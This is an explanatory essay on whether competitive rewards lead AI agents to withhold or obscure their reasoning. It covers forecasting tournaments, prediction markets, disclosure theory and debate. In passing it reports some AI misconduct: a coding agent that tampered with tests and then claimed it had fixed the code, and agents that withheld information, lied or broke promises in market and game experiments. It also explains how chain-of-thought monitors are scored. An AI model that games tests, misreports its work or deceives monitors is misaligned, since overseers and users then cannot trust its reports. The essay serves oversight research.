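# How competitive rewards affect whether AI agents disclose their reasoning

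## What an AI agent can disclose, and how rewards can be competitive

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in steps and can take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Developers increasingly train or rank these agents against one another, for example by having two argue before a judge, several play a game for points, or many enter a forecasting tournament. The people who use the results often cannot check the answers themselves, so they depend on the reasons the agents give. Competition might lead agents to withhold those reasons, but it might also bring them out, since a rival gains by pointing to what an agent left out. Few experiments vary only the competition, so most of the evidence is indirect.

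Rewards shape an agent through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training a model to reason at length before answering, describes a simple version. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, a rule-based checker scored them, and the algorithm computed how far each score r was from the group's average: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. Attempts with a positive A became more probable, and those with a negative A became less probable. All 16 attempts came from the same model, so this comparison is not a contest between agents. The procedure also contains no instruction about openness, so if training changes what the model discloses, it does so through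 the text that affects the score.

### Four kinds of text

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. They call the model Alice when it plays the solver, and Alice's work on one problem illustrates most of the different kinds of text an agent can write.

Alice first writes a private chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In this experiment, neither the judge nor the other player can read it. The reward ignores its content, although Alice loses a point for failing to produce a thinking section in the right format. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this arrangement interests safety researchers because training shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, by whether it leads to a well-rewarded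 answer. The text may therefore contain things that the model would be penalised for showing in its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. DeepSeek, however, rewarded the chain of thought directly for the share of its words that were in the target language. Its safety reward also covered both the reasoning and the final summary, while its helpfulness reward covered only the summary.

The visible explanation comes next, a written solution ending in a final answer. The judge, a smaller and weaker Gemini model, reads it and votes on whether Alice wins, and those votes set the reward. The judge's instructions are about whether the final answer is correct, not how good the argument is, so a better explanation increases the reward only if it makes the judge more likely to accept the answer.

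In a debate, the judge reads everything the agents write to each other. A second player, Bob, critiques Alice's solution, and in a longer version Alice replies. Agents can also message each other without a judge. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave each of ten agents information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent's payoff depended only on the tasks it submitted, so it neither gained nor lost by answering a request.

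The mathematics experiment ends with the verdict, but a user could still ask Alice how it found the answer. Agents routinely give this kind of after-the-fact report when they summarise a finished job. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues show a model that was given an impossible coding task, tampered with the tests and then told the user it had made the fix. A closing summary often counts towards the reward in training, while an answer to a later question may earn nothing. Guan and colleagues also asked follow-up questions and passed the reasoning behind the replies to a monitor, a second model that looks for misbehaviour. In preliminary results, this substantially improved detection in many of their test settings.

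Who reads a text also depends on what the provider releases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw chain of thought, the summary a provider may publish instead, and the explanation written for the user. A summary can omit the hedging and backtracking that would have shown a reader how uncertain the answer was.

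### Withholding, obscuring, faithfulness and monitorability

Withholding means leaving out information or reasons that the agent has. Agents can do this even when they aren't competing for rewards. Several of the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested withheld their pieces of information when other agents asked for them, although they had been told to maximise the group's revenue and gained nothing by withholding.

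Obscuring means giving reasons in a form that hides a flaw, an intention or the real basis of the answer. Alice would be obscuring if it buried a guessed step in a page of correct algebra, and the coding agent that reported a fix was obscuring too.

Faithfulness is how far stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, the model switches to C because of it, and its reasoning then derives C from first principles without mentioning the professor. Li and colleagues set a strict standard, under which the model's internal activations must encode the stated step and that encoding must help cause the output. Researchers can rarely establish both, so many test behaviour instead. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor receives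 a model's answer and chain of thought on one question and guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The faithfulness score is based on how much the chain of thought improves those guesses.

An agent can argue openly and still be unfaithful. Alice might find an answer by spotting a pattern in a few small cases, then present a proof constructed afterwards. Every line of the proof is public and may be true, but the proof did not produce the answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found it. It matters much more for a forecast or a medical recommendation, where the reader cannot verify each step and uses the stated reasons to predict what the agent will do next time.

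Monitorability is how well an observer, or monitor, can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from what it can read. It depends on the monitor as much as on the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful output written in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They measure monitorability by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores about 0.98.

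Li and colleagues ran two studies in which faithfulness and monitorability diverged. In one, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted a buffer overflow that could not happen.

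The other study added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had changed its answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Seven different analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

Messages can also be false without any visible plan to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents made public promises to one another and then chose their moves in a game. With most of the models, agents broke promises and their chain of thought gave no sign that they recognised this. The check would have missed any reasoning that the models didn't put into words.

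### One forecast, scored four ways

An absolute reward depends only on the agent's own performance, and a relative reward depends on doing better than others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the difference with two forecasters who disagree about the same event. One believes it has an 80% chance of happening and the other believes 90%.

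The forecasting platform Metaculus would score them in two ways, described in its *Scores FAQ*. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with a guess of 50% and doesn't depend on other people's forecasts. Its Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score (the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and everyone else's. With two forecasters, one at 90% and the other at 80%, the first gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 12 points, if the event happens, and the second loses the same amount. The table also includes a contest in which the better forecast wins a single prize of 100.

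| Reward | 80% forecast: event happens / does not | 90% forecast: event happens / does not |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score (absolute) | +68 / −132 | +85 / −232 |
| Peer score (relative and zero-sum) | −12 / +69 | +12 / −69 |
| Single prize (winner-take-all) | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |

The Baseline score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect +28 points from reporting 80% and only +21 from reporting 90%. The Peer score keeps this property because it subtracts a rival's score, which the forecaster's own number cannot change. But the Peer score is zero-sum, so a forecaster who shares useful evidence loses the points its rival gains from it, whereas under the Baseline score sharing doesn't lower the forecaster's own score.

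The single prize also changes the best number to report, so an honest report no longer maximises the chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the forecaster reporting 80% wins only if the event fails to happen, which by its own estimate has a 20% chance. If it reported above 90% instead, it would win whenever the event happens, raising its chance to 80%.

A reward can be relative without being zero-sum. If the organisers paid the first forecaster for its margin over the second, and paid the second by the Baseline score, the second would lose nothing when the first did well. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains language models with a reward of this sort. A critic model sees the answers of several generator models and gets a larger reward for being right when they are mostly wrong. The reward compares the critic with the generators' average accuracy, which was measured when the developers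 built the critic's training data, so the critic's success doesn't lower the generators' rewards.

Alice's mathematics problem, unlike the forecasting example, shows that a reward can depend on more of an agent's text without becoming competitive. In one version, Kenton and colleagues scored such problems with an automatic checker, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if not. In another, a judge reads Alice's solution and votes eight times, and her reward is the share of votes in her favour. Both rewards are absolute, but the checker scores only the final answer, while the whole written solution can affect the judge's votes. The debate version makes the reward competitive by adding Bob, who receives whatever share Alice does not. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Their rewards always sum to 1, which is strategically equivalent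 to zero-sum.

### Stakes and rivalry

"High-stakes competition" combines how much an agent stands to gain or lose with how much its result depends on beating others. An agent that will be deleted if it fails a test it takes alone has high stakes but no rival. When two agents compete for a single point, each one's result depends entirely on beating the other, but little is at stake.

Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies prizes for relative performance, offers a way to vary rivalry alone. In *The effect of competition in contests*, Baranski and Goel (2024) hold the total prize fixed and call a contest more competitive if it divides the prize more unequally. With 90 points and four agents, the most competitive contest gives all 90 to the winner, and the least competitive one they consider gives 30 to everyone but the last. Doubling every prize would raise the stakes without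 changing the shares. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) include two other ways to make a contest more competitive: adding contestants and scaling up the whole contest. Both papers study effort, not candour, so only their definitions apply here.

Experiments with language models often introduce a contest and a threat at the same time. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". The comparison group, an ordinary multi-agent debate, had neither the contest nor the threat, so either one could explain a difference in the agents' behavior.

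The size of the stakes alone can change how agents behave. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although in theory the scaling only changes the units and should not affect play. The kind of stake may matter too. In the tool-use tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive reporting by agents, incentives produced the highest rates of deception in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven.

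There are three views on how competition affects disclosure. The first is that it puts those who disclose at a disadvantage. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, argues that forecasters competing for rank do better by withholding good reasoning and new evidence. The second view, which underlies debate, is that competition forces disclosure, because an opponent rewarded for exposing flaws makes them harder to hide. The third is that competition matters little, because an agent learns to hide things in whichever text its reward depends on, with or without an opponent.

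## The view that competition punishes disclosure: evidence from forecasting tournaments

Entrants in forecasting tournaments assign probabilities to future events and are scored and ranked once the events resolve. Platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also let forecasters post comments explaining their forecasts. Rivals can read and use these comments, so the platforms hold one of the few real records of whether competitors share their reasoning. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) draw on that record and their own experience as forecasters to argue that scoring people on comparative accuracy discourages them from sharing information and can reward them for misleading each other.

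### How sharing erases a lead

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same question. A has found a fact that makes the event 90% likely, and forecasts 90%. B hasn't found it and forecasts 50%. The platform uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A's expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. B scores 0.25 whatever happens, so A expects to lead by 0.16.

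If A publishes the fact and B believes it, B also moves to 90% and A loses its lead. A's own expected score is still 0.09, so publishing doesn't reduce A's reward if the reward depends on that score alone. If the reward depends on the gap between the two scores, A loses everything it gained by finding the fact. Anyone relying on the average of the two forecasts would want A to publish, since the average rises from 70% to 90%.

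When the true probability is q, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term is the same for everyone, so A's expected lead is the squared distance between B's forecast and 90%. A therefore gains more by misleading B than by staying silent. If A convinced B that the event was 10% likely, the expected lead would grow from 0.16 to 0.64.

Sempere and Lawsen did not think false information was an urgent problem on forecasting platforms in 2021, but they suspected this was only because the platforms were small. They give an example from PredictIt, a betting market on politics. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. The political scientist Michael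 McDonald believed the pollsters mainly wanted to fool the press and that profit was a lesser motive. The case is therefore better evidence that false information moves prices than that traders plant it.

A can also lose much of its lead without explaining its forecast. If B sees A's 90% and moves halfway towards it, to 70%, the lead falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Keeping its reasoning private therefore protects A only to the extent that B distrusts the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen raise this objection themselves, noting that forecasters on Good Judgment Open can see each other's probabilities, and that an unexplained 100% from someone with a good record suggests that they know something.

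They also point out that forecasters who post weak reasoning often get corrected, which improves their accuracy. But correcting a rival also gives up an advantage, so in a two-person contest it is better to leave the mistake alone. In a large tournament the disadvantage is much smaller, because improving one rival's score by 0.16 changes the average of 100 rivals by only 0.0016. A new fact posted in public, however, helps every rival who reads it. We should therefore expect large tournaments to discourage sharing evidence more than they discourage criticism.

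### What the top forecasters did

Sempere and Lawsen looked up how often Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on the questions they answered. From first place to tenth, the forecasters commented on 5.5%, 16%, 21%, 6%, 12%, 60%, 1.5%, 0.7%, 6% and 15% of their questions. On Good Judgment Open, most forecasts had a blank comment.

One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". This is only one person's account, but it is the paper's most direct evidence because the forecaster gave a motive and reported a stronger effect where money was involved. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize, attracted few forecasts in its first round, and the organisers then required at least three comments from each participant. Under such a rule, forecasters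 can still choose which reasons to include in their comments.

The comment rates are harder to interpret because nobody measured how often similar people comment on similar questions when only their own accuracy counts. The top ten may also be unusual. Under the points system that Metaculus used at the time, a forecaster generally had to be both wrong and confident to lose points, so forecasters gained by answering as many questions as possible. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster, thought that someone who just copied the community's median could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one member of the top ten was less accurate per question than the community forecast. People who answer hundreds of questions by adjusting the median slightly may have little incentive to withhold their reasoning.

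Explaining a forecast also takes time that entrants could spend on other questions. Organisers often ask 30 or more questions so that they can distinguish skill from luck, and entrants gain more by getting each one roughly right than by documenting one of them well. By 2024, some forecasters were arguing that tournaments discard the facts and models behind the numbers, which they considered the most valuable thing tournaments produce. A minister who reads that an event has a 30% chance can't tell which developments should change that estimate, or whether it already accounts for what the ministry knows. The minister could work out both from a short model with its sources. The comments that people do write are hard to combine, because a platform can't average arguments the way it averages probabilities.

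This shortage of time would reduce commenting even without rivalry, because an absolute score for the number doesn't reward the explanation either. An absolute score can even lead people to withhold forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, because even giving the true probability would be expected to worsen the average. With an average of 0.09, A should skip everything between 10% and 90%, which includes most of the questions a client would want help with.

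### How rankings can favour those who share less

People who don't share their findings can fill the top places in a tournament even if none of them is withholding information to win. Suppose A and B are equally good researchers, and over ten questions each finds the decisive fact on a different five. A always posts what it finds and B never does, perhaps because B is busy. Both forecast 90% on A's five questions, but on B's five only B does, while A stays at 50%. B's expected average Brier score is 0.09 and A's is 0.17. Lower scores are better, so B ranks above A despite being no better at research.

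Sempere and Lawsen argue that, over time, this would move forecasters who share less to the top of the leaderboard and push down those who share more. Some forecasters would also learn to share less without thinking about it, by treating their rank as feedback on how they work. Others would anticipate the problem and share only with each other.

Their data cannot test this, since a single snapshot doesn't show whether comment rates fell as prizes grew or whether frequent commenters dropped down the rankings. The forecaster who commented on 60% of questions ranked sixth, so a forecaster could share a lot and still rank high. Sempere and Lawsen also describe Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as healthy communities whose members disapprove of pursuing accuracy at others' expense, but they were unsure whether this would last because cash prizes on Metaculus were still fairly new.

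### Prizes for the top places

Rivalry can distort forecasts as well as suppress explanations. In the earlier example of a single prize, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely does better by reporting more than 90%. This is a simple case of a result from *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007). The paper models two forecasters who each receive a proper score but also care about beating the other. It proves that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, and works out how a decision maker should revise the probability of the event after seeing their reports.

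Changing the scoring formula does not solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking the winner must involve some randomness to make the honest report strictly better than every alternative. A rule without randomness has only a few possible outcomes (A wins, B wins), while a forecaster can report infinitely many numbers, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

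Sempere and Lawsen estimated the size of the incentive to misreport by simulating tournaments. Each question had a numerical answer drawn from a distribution, and one forecaster knew that distribution exactly. In a tournament of five questions with 30 rivals, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time by reporting honestly, not much better than the 9.7% expected if all 31 entrants were equally skilled. Misreporting the centre and spread of one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and misreporting the spread of two forecasts raised it to 17.3%.

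With about ten questions, the gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller. Adding entrants increases that gain. In a simulation with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some groups of less accurate forecasters did so about 15% of the time. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful entrants were skilled forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last of the four groups, behind even the unskilled forecasters, whose errors sometimes improved their scores by chance.

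Andrew Landgraf used this kind of reasoning to win the 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. An honest explanation of that entry would have included guesses about rivals' entries as well as evidence about basketball.

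Exaggeration therefore affects explanations too. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely but enters 97% has to either obscure their reasoning by leaving out the doubts behind the 80% or give an explanation that contradicts the 97%. The combined forecast might still be good. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. A likely reason is that honest forecasters all count the same public information, so the average gives too little weight to what each one knows privately. But a client who relies on a single forecaster doesn't get this benefit, and better averaging methods can make use of honest reports.

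A lottery in which better scores earn a higher chance of the prize can make honest forecasts optimal again, but agents still have a reason to keep evidence private. If A's chance of winning is (1 + its lead in Brier points) / 2, A expects a 58% chance if it keeps the fact to itself and a 50% chance if it tells B.

Some distortion on these platforms came from the scoring method rather than from competition. Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, so the first few forecasts counted for more if the question resolved early. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question about an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If the event doesn't happen then, the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who believed 10% would get the best expected score by entering 74% for those two weeks, whether or not the platform compared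 forecasters with each other.

### When traders delay or hide what they know

Prediction markets give people another way to profit from private information. Many use an automated market maker that always quotes a probability. A trader who changes the quote from r to p gains ln(p/r) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. Someone who trades only once does best by moving the quote to their true belief, but someone who can trade again may prefer to wait or to mislead other traders first.

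*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that the right choice depends on how the traders' information is related. Suppose A can trade first and third, and B can trade second. In one market, they bet on whether a factory used good materials. The chance that it did is 50%, and each trader has run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. In the other market, they bet on an event that happens only if two conditions hold. Each condition has a 50% chance, A knows whether the first holds, and B knows whether the second does. The table gives A's expected profit, multiplied by 100.

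| What A and B know | A reveals at once | A waits until B has traded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of the same materials | 19 | 13 |
| One condition each, both needed | 22 | 35 |

When both traders have tested the same thing, A should trade early, because B's trade would reveal much of what A knows. If each instead knows whether one of the two conditions holds, B's trade makes A's information more valuable, because once B has revealed that the second condition holds, A can move the quote from 50% to 0% or 100%. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the general version of this three-turn result, and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends it to any number of traders. If the traders' signals reinforce each other strongly enough, the traders delay as long as they can in every equilibrium.

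Chen and colleagues also consider bluffing, or betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and then profiting from their mistakes. If the traders' signals are independent once the true outcome is fixed, as with the two tests, immediate honest betting is the only equilibrium, so bluffing is unprofitable. If the signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as with votes in an election, honest betting is not an equilibrium. In that case, if traders have unlimited turns, no equilibrium reveals all their information in a finite number of trades. Shrinking the payoff from later trades reduces the incentive to hold back information.

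Much of this hiding is temporary. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proves that for a broad class of bets he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information as trading nears its end. If the price were still wrong, at least one trader would know enough to profit by moving it.

A bet on whether two coins landed the same way is not separable. Each trader has seen one coin, which gives no information about whether the two match, so both accept a price of 50% even though together they know the answer. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in what the traders know can destroy separability.

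Prices in laboratory markets with human traders reveal less information than the theorem might suggest. Page and Siemroth analyzed 664 of these markets and found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because traders failed to work out what others' trades implied, rather than because traders deliberately withheld information.

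Even a market that works perfectly reveals only a probability. A price of 97% could be based on two product tests, an insider's tip or a rumour, and a reader can't tell which. Ostrovsky's result therefore eases the worry that traders will withhold information, but it has little bearing on whether they will disclose their reasons.

### From people to AI agents

Two complications in the human evidence matter less for AI agents. A language model can write an explanation quickly, so lack of time is less likely to explain a blank comment. People may also share their reasoning because they enjoy respect or want to be useful, whereas reinforcement learning favours those habits only if they raise the score. Sempere and Lawsen draw a similar distinction between platforms, which only give incentives to people who already have their own aims, and training, which shapes the forecaster itself.

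The argument that rankings favour secretive people applies more directly to AI agents. Training could reinforce an agent for sharing less even if the agent never planned to withhold anything. A person might not notice the disadvantage of sharing, because results on single questions are so noisy. In the example with A and B, a silent A beats B by 0.24 points when the event happens and loses by 0.56 when it doesn't. Over thousands of training questions, A's average advantage of 0.16 points would be easy to detect.

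Competition would punish an agent for disclosing its reasoning only if rivals could read that reasoning before submitting their own forecasts, and if their scores affected the agent's reward. If agents forecast separately and the organisers publish all the explanations afterwards, an explanation can't help a rival on the same question, even in a winner-take-all contest. It could still teach rivals a method to use on the next question.

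The closest experiment with AI agents is a prediction-market study, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026). Three language-model agents traded on a yes-or-no question, each holding part of the information needed to answer it. On every turn, an agent chose a trade and wrote a justification that only it could read later. In half of the markets, it also wrote a public comment.

Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40. This difference is weak evidence of withholding, because the private messages also had to justify the trade. Galanis therefore had another model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's information, avoided revealing it or stated the opposite. Agents were most guarded in the first round. They withheld and lied more when the question required harder reasoning about what the others knew. Allowing comments did not make the final prices more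 accurate.

However, the agents did not follow the incentives closely. Telling them to maximise profit over all their trades, instead of only the current one, had no robust effect on whether they withheld information or lied. An agent has nothing to lose by being honest on its last turn, yet the agents that traded first and second were little or no more open on theirs. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and openness rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were always the third agent's turns. It rose in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where that agent would trade again.

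Galanis did not test agents that shared their profits, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry caused the withholding. The agents were also following prompts and had never been trained on their trading results. The eight models whose messages Galanis analysed date from January 2026 or earlier. In a later set of markets, Galanis gave the agents a written summary of the first set, and they withheld and lied more. But the summary included the finding that public comments had made no difference to accuracy, which may have given the agents less reason to write informative ones.

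## The view that a rival makes concealment costly: the theory of debate

Publishing reasons in a forecasting tournament helps rivals catch up. But in a debate, an agent gains by showing the judge whatever supports its answer, and its rival gains by telling the judge what the agent left out. Economists studied when such incentives lead to disclosure long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and they started with a case that has no rival.

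### Why silence gives a seller away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a seller who knows facts about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. The seller can report or conceal any fact but cannot misreport one, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose the product has one of five equally likely quality levels, from 1 to 5, and the seller holds a certificate showing which. A buyer who hears nothing might assume the average, 3, so sellers at levels 4 and 5 do better by showing the certificate. Once they do, only sellers at levels 1, 2 and 3 stay silent. The buyer should then expect an average quality of 2 from a silent seller, so a seller at level 3 prefers to disclose. That leaves levels 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a seller at level 2 discloses as well. Only a seller at level 1 stays silent, and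 the buyer can infer that level without seeing the certificate.

Milgrom proves the general version, using an argument he credits to the economist Sanford Grossman. If the buyer always acts on its best interpretation of the seller's report, then in equilibrium the seller conceals nothing that would affect the purchase.

The result holds only if the buyer can check the seller's claims and is suspicious of silence. If the buyer kept valuing silence at 3, sellers at levels 1 and 2 could hide indefinitely. The buyer must also know that the seller has something to report. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of all sellers have no certificate and cannot prove it. Silent sellers then include many of average quality, so the buyer should value silence at about 2.6, and a seller at level 2 can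 safely hide among them. A judge of AI agents is often in the same position as this buyer, because an agent can claim that a doubt it withheld never occurred to it.

A buyer with limited attention also learns less. In a second version of the model, the seller has many pieces of data but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can then conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

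### What a rival adds

Suppose a competitor also knows the quality level and wants the buyer to think it is low. Even a naive buyer who always takes silence to mean level 3 will then get the right answer every time, without thinking about anyone's motives. The seller discloses levels 4 and 5 and the competitor discloses levels 1 and 2, so if neither speaks, the level is 3.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) similarly conclude in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough if the decision maker is neither. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less sophistication and prior knowledge. This is the main attraction of debate for supervising AI, where the judge may know much less than the agents.

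Opposed interests are not enough to ensure disclosure if each side can disclose only its own information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, and each company decides whether to publish a test that shows which patients its drug works for. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more than 50% likely to work. The table gives each company's share of all patients.

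| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% / 25% | 40% / 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20% / 40% | 34% / 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so competition has reduced disclosure and patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both published. If each company could also publish tests of its competitor's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, because each would want to expose the other.

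Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, only if each party could reveal alone anything that all of them could reveal together. Forecasting tournaments don't meet this condition, because a forecaster who has found a decisive fact may be the only one who can publish it. A debate between two copies of the same model comes closer, because each copy probably has most of the information the other has.

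### When nobody can check the claims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, in which an informed sender can claim anything without penalty and the receiver cannot verify the claim. The paper shows that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to pay exactly what the product is worth, and the seller wants the buyer to pay 10 more than that. If the buyer believed exact figures, a seller whose product is worth 40 would claim 50, so the buyer cannot trust exact figures. The buyer can still trust a vaguer statement. If the seller can report only whether quality is above or below 30, the buyer pays the midpoint of the reported range, which is 65 or 15. A seller at exactly 30 wants a price of 40, which is halfway between the two.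 Sellers below 30 therefore prefer 15 and sellers above 30 prefer 65, so no seller gains by lying.

With a gap of 10 between what the two sides want, an equilibrium has at most two ranges. A gap of 2 allows up to five, and a gap of 25 or more allows no communication. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the receiver can do better when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

A debater that cares only about winning wants the judge to accept its answer whether or not it is true, so its bare assurance that it is right carries no information. But Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by the economist Marco Battaglini that two senders can reveal everything through cheap talk if the question has more than one dimension. Still, most of the case for debate depends on giving the judge something to check.

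### Debate as a training game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI agents by having them argue before a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. Each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

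The proposal depends on it being true that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other missed.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a new fact that the previous speaker had no reason to mention. The debate ends when one agent accepts that it can add nothing that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

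A debate follows a single line of argument to the point where the agents disagree, so the agents don't list everything relevant to the choice. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. An agent that abandons its answer halfway through and proposes Hawaii loses. The judge sees only a small part of the case for the winning answer and has to infer the rest from the fact that a capable opponent found nothing better to attack.

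The same inference lets the judge rely on claims without checking each one. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, that suggests Alice is telling the truth. One pixel can therefore support all the claims in a conversation. But some evidence must be impossible to fake, so two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody can ever show the judge the coin.

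Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing bright pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

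Much of this advantage came from making the liar choose its false digit in advance. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not show a dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. If so, the liar did best where the rules stopped its rival from showing counter-evidence. The programs searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment tests the game and not whether training would find these strategies.

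### How much a weak judge could decide

Irving and colleagues also ask how hard a question debate could settle in principle. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can answer some questions alone. If one agent supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to check. It can settle harder questions if a rival can object and the first agent can reply. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

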